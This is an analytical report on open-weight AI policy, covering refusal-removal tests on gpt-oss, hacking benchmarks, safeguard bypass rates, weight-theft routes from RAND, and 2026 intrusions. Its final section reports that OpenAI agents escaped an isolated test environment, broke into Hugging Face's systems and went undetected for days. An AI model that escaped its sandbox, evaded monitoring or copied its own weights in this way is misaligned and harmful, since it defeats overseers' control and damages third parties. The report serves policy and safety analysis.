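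An outside test supports the view that the model is still good at hacking. AISI ran it on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in June. Moonshot's weights became available about five months later, in November, with no outer safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

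Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

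For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. They tested it on planning, on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Its scores rose substantially on many of the tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, and it scored below o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time, on every in-house biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. In separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1 with a browser by 3 to 5 points.

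The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed. On simulated networks it never succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

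OpenAI tested whether an attacker could bring the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

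OpenAI had an interest in that answer, but it tried harder than most developers have to make its own model dangerous. The study may understate the risk because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. But Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models they used for comparison, so gpt-oss may have added even less than it appeared to. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of small steps could eventually make a High-level model available to everyone.

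The reassuring result for gpt-oss does not justify the same confidence about the models of late 2026. In OpenAI's tests, the attacker had to add abilities that the model lacked, and mostly failed. An attacker with Mythos 5.1 would start with a model that, by Anthropic's assessment, could already help a near-novice make a known weapon, so the attacker might only need to remove its refusals.

### What still limits a holder

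Hardware is only a modest obstacle to running the largest models, since a single rented server can run Kimi K3. Fine-tuning one takes more hardware, because the machines must store several extra numbers for each weight during training. An amateur could avoid that expense by downloading a version that someone else had already altered. A thief who keeps a stolen model secret must alter it without outside help.

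Skill matters most when the holder wants to add abilities, and removing refusals takes less of it. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

Building a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A model can only provide advice, and even that has weaknesses. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams, some of them experts, had 16 hours to work on research problems with Mythos 5.2. One problem concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model misjudged how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered.

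Hackers have fewer physical steps to complete, and their main obstacle is their targets' defences. An attacker can make hundreds of attempts against a copy of an open-source program on a private machine. Wallace and colleagues think that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, where each failure may alert the owner. This protection is shrinking because stronger models need fewer attempts, but some of it remains, as neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest cyber range.

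## The dispute over publishing powerful models

People who want developers to keep the weights of powerful models private rely on five claims, though they seldom set them out separately:

1. The model can do grave harm.
2. Its safeguards do not survive release.
3. Release is permanent.
4. Holding the weights back keeps the model's abilities scarce for long enough to matter.
5. The company that holds the weights deserves trust.

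The argument depends on all five. Guarding a harmless model benefits nobody, and guarding a dangerous one achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable one a week later. Supporters of open weights accept part of this argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a multi-company open letter against restrictions, acknowledges that developers cannot control published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The companies disagree with supporters of restrictions mainly about how much harm a release adds, how long such models stay scarce and who ends up with the power.

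### Whether a published model can do grave harm

The best evidence concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants.) Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model with similar abilities that anyone could download.

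*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) tabulates test results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a model tries to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a private copy of a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

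Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and four successes in 100 are not many, but other testers also rate the model highly. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Z.AI had worked towards this by having the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot later removed this kind of training material from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

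Sceptics reply that such models add little to what skilled people can do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without a model like Mythos. But an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

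Another reason for doubt came from a joint US and British government test of Kimi K3 in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. By September, Kimi K3's result no longer represented the best open-weight model, but the closed models' result still qualifies Anthropic's comparison. If the testers ran the benchmark in roughly the same way, the leading closed models were already well ahead of Mythos Preview by July, so GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview but not with the leading closed models.

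Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, that as of July 2026 there was no public evidence of an open-weight model making catastrophic harm much easier, though Buytaert thinks such a model is only a matter of time. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe so far, because the models keep improving and few people check them for dangerous abilities before release. The claim of grave harm now has good support for hacking, but the published evidence on open-weight models is much thinner for biological weapons.

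### Marginal risk and the burden of proof

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Suppose attackers succeed in 2% of their attempts with existing tools and would succeed in 3% with a newly published model. The release then adds one percentage point to their success rate. If they could already download an equally good model, the release would add nothing, however dangerous both models were.

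If a release is judged by its marginal risk, whoever wants to stop it has to show that stopping it would help. If it is judged only by the model's abilities, the developer has to show that the model is safe. Buytaert favors the marginal-risk approach and proposes that a government block a release only if it has clear evidence on two points. The release must make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use. Blocking it must also meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than just move access to another country or website.

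How much new ability GLM-5.3 added depends on what it is compared with. It added none compared with Mythos Preview, but attackers could not get Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model they could already get from Z.AI, had failed all 100 control tasks. The sensible baseline is what an attacker can obtain, with whatever safeguards still work, and by that standard GLM-5.3 added a good deal. A Western government would have struggled to prevent its release, since a ban in Washington or Brussels would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing in China.

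A weakness of this approach, which OpenAI's researchers noted with gpt-oss, is that many small steps can add up to a large one. Measuring from a fixed date, or from the best model public a year earlier, would detect some of this cumulative change.

Demanding clear evidence is also poorly suited to a decision that nobody can reverse. Özcan and colleagues point out that people may learn a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release. In the earlier example of option value, a 5% chance of serious danger was enough to make waiting the better choice, but it falls far short of clear evidence, so the release would go ahead under Buytaert's test. It seems more reasonable to require less proof as the possible harm grows. Buytaert partly accepts this by reserving the test for catastrophes and conceding that the release of such a model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful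 control.

### Whether hosted models are any safer

The open letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. So the ability to remove safeguards from open weights is a reason to keep weights private only if safeguards on hosted models are more reliable.

At present, safeguards seem to work better on hosted models than on models with published weights. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own defences well, so the comparison may favour Claude. Skilled attackers also find ways around hosted safeguards, but the developer can then repair them. CAISI had earlier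 found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits over many steps.

The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.AI has systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is in the weights, and Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's restraints at about $1,200. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but it works much better for biology than for hacking.

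### Permanence as a benefit

Users of open weights often want the permanence that worries safety researchers. Vonk, who regularly argues for running models at home, values the fact that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it until July. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 within days of the withdrawal, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Businesses that downloaded GLM-5.2 could expect to keep it permanently.

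Jeremy Howard, of the machine-learning education group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restrictions can be permanent too. He fears that rules limiting full access to a few companies would give those companies so much power that nobody could later undo the rules. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes caution has no downside. But a legislature can repeal a law, even if lobbying makes that difficult, whereas no one can recall published weights. Howard's argument is strongest against a general licensing system and much weaker against a decision to delay one model's release.

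### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Holding back weights keeps an ability scarce only until someone publishes a model that has it. Several groups have measured how long that takes, mostly by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first closed model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. AISI ran its own hacking tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time.

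| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

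Open-weight models fall further behind each day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind, about three months more than Kimi. Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out that year, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. AISI did find a narrower gap in hacking than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

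Barry's figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests. If Barry counts back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's launch in August, that gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. An index that combines many tests would then place GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's two benchmarks put them almost level. Anthropic may have picked tests on which GLM-5.3 does unusually well, or the index may give too little weight to the skill that made Mythos Preview alarming.

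All of these measurements may overstate or understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* describes a "winner's curse", in which the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky score. Benchmark testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so the luck tends to favour closed models and exaggerate the lag. Mozilla notes a bias in the other direction. Testers score Fable 5 as customers receive it, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, so the underlying model may be better than its score. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and says that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

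A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

### What a few months buy

How much it helps to delay publishing a model's weights depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose a new hacking model, once public, causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders repair most of the flaws it can exploit, and 2 units a month after that. Suppose also that the repairs take six months. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, the harm over those six months totals 60. If the developer withholds the weights for four months but gives defenders the model immediately, attackers have it for only the last two months of repairs, and the harm over that period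 is 20. But if defenders start work only when the weights are published, the harm during repairs is again 60, just four months later.

Anthropic tried to give defenders an advantage through Project Glasswing, which, according to Fasano and colleagues, let trusted organisations find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But someone then has to write a repair for each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install it, which hospitals and small firms often do late. The companies behind the open letter therefore argue that defenders everywhere need models as good as the attackers'. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, so the disagreement is about who should have such a model first. A head start for the people who maintain widely used software seems worth having, even if everyone else benefits only through their updates.

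The lag exists partly because other developers choose to publish as soon as they can, and one company's restraint cannot change that. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI could delay its own models but not Z.AI's, so restraint by the leading companies is useful only until the next capable open release.

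Delaying the spread of powerful models by a few months would do very little against biological threats, because vaccines, detection systems and controls on laboratory supplies take years to put in place. If open-weight models match the biological abilities that Anthropic reported in Mythos 5.1 after the usual lag, they will do so long before these defences are ready, unless their developers filter those abilities out. Limiting access is therefore easiest to justify for hacking, where the harm is smaller and repairs are quick. To guard against the worst harms, access would have to stay limited for years, which would require the cooperation of every developer able to build such a model.

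### The case for open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026, is the broadest recent statement of the case for publishing model weights. Microsoft organised it, and in *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies that signed. Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or applications, and would profit from cheap models. Their financial interest, like Anthropic's, is a reason to check their claims, but it does not determine whether their arguments are sound.

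The signatories first argue that open weights lower costs and increase competition. With open weights, a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save expensive frontier models for the few tasks that need them. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to the same model, which pushes prices down. Mozilla found that one open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index at 30% of the price. Özcan and colleagues caution that few studies have measured the economic benefit of open-weight AI itself, and that people mostly infer it from the benefit of open-source software. By one 2024 estimate, open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run.

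Published weights also offer users privacy and independence. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers need not send patient records to another company, and a business keeps the value of what it adds to the model. Mozilla gives examples of people who could not have rented what they needed. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

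These are good reasons to publish most models. They count for less with the most powerful ones, since a cassava model poses no threat and the people who want to hold back sensitive models do not propose to restrict it. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and argue that one policy should not cover them all. Of these benefits, competition suffers most when the strongest models are held back, because a company that can download only harmless models cannot compete at the frontier.

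Independent research also needs strong models. Outsiders with the weights can retrain a model, examine its internal workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear. The signatories compare this with open-source software, in which many people find and repair flaws. The comparison works for finding flaws but is weaker for repairing them. A programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can yet do that with a trillion weights, and a corrected model does not replace the copies already in use. A developer could also give researchers full access without publishing the weights, but it would then decide who scrutinizes its model.

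Finally, the signatories argue that if much of the economy relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a mild example. A technical fault, a bankruptcy or a political dispute could have the same effect at a worse moment.

### Whether the holder deserves trust

Howard gives the most developed argument against leaving the strongest systems with a few firms, in reply to a 2023 white paper that proposed licensing advanced models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safety can allow the public only a narrow, filtered service, while people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference in access becomes a difference in power, and ambitious people will try to overcome it by training their own models, stealing existing ones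 or getting jobs that give them access. Howard expects a few groups to end up more powerful than any state.

Some of Howard's argument now describes real products. Anthropic decides who gets Mythos and who gets Fable, and with Project Glasswing it chose which organisations could look for flaws first. His conclusion that weights should be published is less secure. Publishing them would give everyone the same file, but a company with a million chips could still run far more copies than a university with eight. It would also arm the people Howard most fears. And the insiders' advantage is limited as long as open-weight models are only months behind, at least for the models the public knows about.

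On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

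Anthropic concedes in its reply that control over the weights keeps a model away from outsiders who would misuse it, but does not protect against misuse by the company itself or against a model that causes harm while in the company's hands. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions a case from the summer in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, even though the weights had not leaked.

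A week before the Axios report, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included safety researchers, people who want faster development, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

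Distrust of Anthropic is not by itself a reason to publish its weights, because publication would give the same model to people who deserve even less trust. Someone who distrusts the company could instead conclude that outsiders should inspect it, or that it should not build such models at all. But the claim that the developer deserves trust is the weakest of the five. Companies that want the public to accept their control over sensitive models would have a better argument if it relied more on outside checks and less on their own good intentions.

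### Release by tested risk, and delayed release

Several proposals avoid a general rule for or against publishing. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. A developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that it or others can control those risks, and would restrict or withhold more dangerous models. The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed standard. As they point out, one company can do little testing and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Some developers have no safety framework, and outsiders cannot verify whether the others follow theirs.

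Buytaert and Howard would rely mostly on controls other than restricting publication. Buytaert would normally allow publication and make each party responsible for what it controls: developers for testing, download sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what the model is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. Howard would regulate dangerous uses and protect sensitive equipment, such as benchtop machines that print DNA. Rules for products do little to stop a criminal with a private server, but a DNA printer that blocks dangerous orders works against anyone, whichever model they used. Such protections are worth having under any policy on weights, but they take time to build, which is an argument for delaying publication.

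Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until security partners had tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds. The delay gave the partners time to look for flaws, but Anthropic's testers easily got past the model's safeguards a few weeks later, which suggests that the delay did not produce safeguards that could remain effective once the weights were public.

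How long a developer should wait depends on the danger. If the danger is hacking, it could publish once defenders have fixed the flaws its model finds, or once people can download an equally capable model and publishing its own would add almost no risk. An open-weight company that waits loses some downloads and attention, though it can sell hosted access in the meantime. If competitors do not wait, it loses more, because whoever publishes first attracts the users, and its delay may not protect anyone.

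## How weights leave the developer without permission

A developer that decides not to publish a model can still lose the weights to a hacker or a disgruntled employee, or through a supplier with poor security. A 2024 RAND study is the most detailed public account of how this could happen. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two people who study insider threats. They sorted possible attackers into five classes, listed 38 routes to the weights, and asked the experts how feasible each route was for each class.

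### Who might take the weights

RAND defines the classes by the resources behind an operation, and each class can do everything the weaker ones can.

| Class | Typical operation | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Simple attacks, often on anyone who happens to be vulnerable | Hobbyist hackers |
| Opportunistic professionals | Moderate effort, with no strong interest in one target | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
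| Crime syndicates and insiders | A sustained effort, or misuse of access the person already has | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| Standard state operations | The routine work of leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 such operations a year | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| Top-priority state operations | The handful of operations a government cares about most | The most capable states |

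RAND groups criminal syndicates and employees with a grudge together because a strong defence against either takes about the same investment.

RAND classifies attackers by their capabilities, without considering what they would do with a stolen model. A state gains most by keeping its copy secret, whereas a criminal group might sell copies and an employee with a cause might post the file online. Criminal groups and employees could therefore do more than the most capable states to spread a model so widely that it can't be recovered. A state may also fail to keep its copy secret. RAND notes that Chinese state hackers have several times obtained the US National Security Agency's knowledge of software flaws, years before the public learned of them.

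### The 38 routes

RAND included a route if it found a real attack that had used it, if most experts who commented considered the route new but likely, or if several experts said such attacks had happened but had not become public. Most of the documented cases come from outside AI.

| Category | Routes | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attackers got into the password manager LastPass through an employee's home computer, which lacked a security update more than two years old |
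| Misusing someone's login | 4 | A hacker entered Uber's systems in 2022 by tricking staff |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines and weakened its products |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted memory stick with security plans in the street |
| Attacking AI software or the model itself | 5 | Someone slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a common tool for building models |
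| Reaching supposedly closed networks or data | 3 | The CIA eavesdropped on an Egyptian cipher machine from the office below the embassy |
| Physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as night cleaners planted devices that record typing in a London bank |
| Suppliers | 3 | Hackers reached the American retailer Target through the firm that maintained its heating and ventilation |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | US authorities arrested two sailors in 2023 for passing military information to China for bribes |

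The experts scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation using that route is to get an attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores probably overstate how easy it would be to steal weights from a well-defended developer. But an attacker who can try many times has a better chance than the score suggests.

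Eight of the routes scored 1 for every class of attacker below the state operations and higher for at least one of the two state classes. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may have no plan for these routes. RAND thinks, for example, that only a few capable states could break the encryption methods on which most security depends. States can also collect software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the company. RAND points out that a defence that works against an attacker with two unknown flaws may fail against one with fifty. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights from the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

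The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and what weaker attackers could do, but disagreed much more about physical break-ins, suppliers, human spies and the abilities of states. One disputed route was using a machine's electrical signals or sounds to work out what it is processing. An attacker might obtain the key that decrypts the weights this way, though many people consider the weights file itself far too large to steal by this method. The experts agreed mainly that nobody knew how well attacks specific to AI would work. Some thought it would be very easy to reconstruct the weights from a model's answers, and others thought it obviously impossible. RAND's scores are therefore least reliable for the most dangerous attackers.

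The RAND experts' judgments are also more than two years old. In 2024 an unknown flaw in widely used software cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million on the open market, a price that kept many attackers out. Models such as GLM-5.3 can now find such flaws with little human help, so some ways of stealing weights that the experts thought difficult for criminals have probably become easier. Developers can use the same models to check their own systems, but an attacker may need only one important flaw that they failed to find and repair.

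### Why one weak point is enough

Suppose an attacker can try nine independent routes. Eight of them have a 1% chance of success each, and the ninth has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^8 × 0.70 ≈ 35%

Halving the risk on all eight strong routes lowers the total only to about 33%, while halving it on the weak one alone lowers the total to about 22%. RAND makes the same point without numbers, saying that better protection against hacking doesn't compensate for a gap in physical security or an employee who takes bribes.

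An attacker may need to complete several steps in a row to steal model weights, so a defence that stops any one step stops the whole attempt. Layers of defence are therefore useful, as long as no route goes around them all.

Weights can also leave through forgotten copies. Training a model leaves intermediate versions behind, engineers make backups, and a researcher may copy the weights for a week's work and never delete them. The security team can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. RAND reports that Uber lost user data this way when attackers found backups in a less protected part of its systems.

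RAND's experts worried about insiders more consistently than about almost anything else. An employee may already have the access that an outsider would spend months trying to get, and some legal or technical staff can bypass normal controls in an emergency. Spies can seek an employee's help without admitting who they work for. They can tell someone who believes in openness that the aim is transparency, or tell someone who fears AI that the aim is to slow it down. Such a story would be easy to invent because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether their strongest models are safe to release. States can also train people to apply for jobs at a target company, and criminals can threaten an employee's family. Many insiders who cause a breach do so by mistake.

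Weights are still harder for an insider to take than ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study of how to protect know-how, lists 44 routes and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights.

An AI developer's security also depends on its suppliers, including people it has never met. It relies on chip makers, cloud companies, contractors and a lot of free software, much of it maintained by volunteers. In 2022, hackers breached Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of its suppliers and gained access to 366 of Okta's customers.

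To protect their weights, OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the guards, technicians and equipment at their cloud partners' data centres as well as on security in their own offices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The risk also depends on the country where a data centre is located. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres nationwide and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. RAND mostly assumes a foreign government acting in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use force or hacking at home.

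### Two intrusions in 2026

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, this happened the day Anthropic announced the model. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models. The contractor's employee then let colleagues in, according to Tom's Hardware. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

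These people used the model without permission but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy it, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But one contractor and one supplier's leak were enough to defeat a restriction that Anthropic had presented as a safety measure.

The more serious break-in, at OpenAI, took place on 25 July and became public on 13 September. Three researchers carried it out for Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes as a small firm in India. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, helped them find a flaw in that software that gave them control of the forum. A mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and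 through those accounts they reached OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after they had begun looking.

The researchers submitted a harmless proposed change to the code to prove what they could do. They say they avoided learning anything sensitive, and they stopped the same day. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500, but noted that its reward programme excluded attacks on the forum. The researchers believed they might also have been able to reach staff emails and Slack messages, but they did not claim to have reached any model weights.

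Access to code does not by itself give access to weights, and because the researchers stopped, nobody knows how much further they could have gone. A hostile group would have had reason to continue, because internal code can show where a company keeps valuable files and sometimes contains passwords. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub exposed a password, key or similar secret. The case also supports the worry about suppliers, because the attack began with software that OpenAI did not write, on a website that few people would have thought important to the company's security.

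### What an empty record is worth

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since. The LLaMA and Mistral weights leaked through people who had legitimate access, so those leaks don't contradict this.

The public record may leave out many thefts. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it. The Blaze, summarising press reports, writes that a hacker got into an OpenAI staff discussion forum in April 2023, and that executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not obtained information about customers or partners. National security experts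 told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

The record's value as evidence depends on what share of thefts would become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model at 20%. If they think only one such theft in ten would become public, an empty record should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If they think nine in ten would, it should lower their estimate to about 2%.

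The record is more informative about thieves who want to sell or publish what they take than about those who keep it secret, because people would probably notice a leading closed model circulating online. It is fairly good evidence that nobody has yet stolen such a model and released it publicly, but very little help in judging whether a government has a secret copy.

### Whether a model could copy itself out

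Some researchers worry that an AI agent skilled at hacking could break into the system that stores its own weights and send a copy elsewhere. This seems less far-fetched since July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI reports that the models were trying to solve hacking exercises. They exploited a flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help. The models were still running at OpenAI while they sent commands to outside systems, so OpenAI could still switch them off. If a model copied its weights to a computer elsewhere, switching off the original would not stop the copy. To run a copy elsewhere, the model would have to reach the weights file, move it past any limits on outgoing data and find hardware able to run it.

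The incident is also relevant to theft by people, because OpenAI was slow to notice it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and that OpenAI says it has since improved those systems.

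The agents involved in the break-in reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, though it did not know which model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. A careful human thief would probably attract much less attention.

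## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

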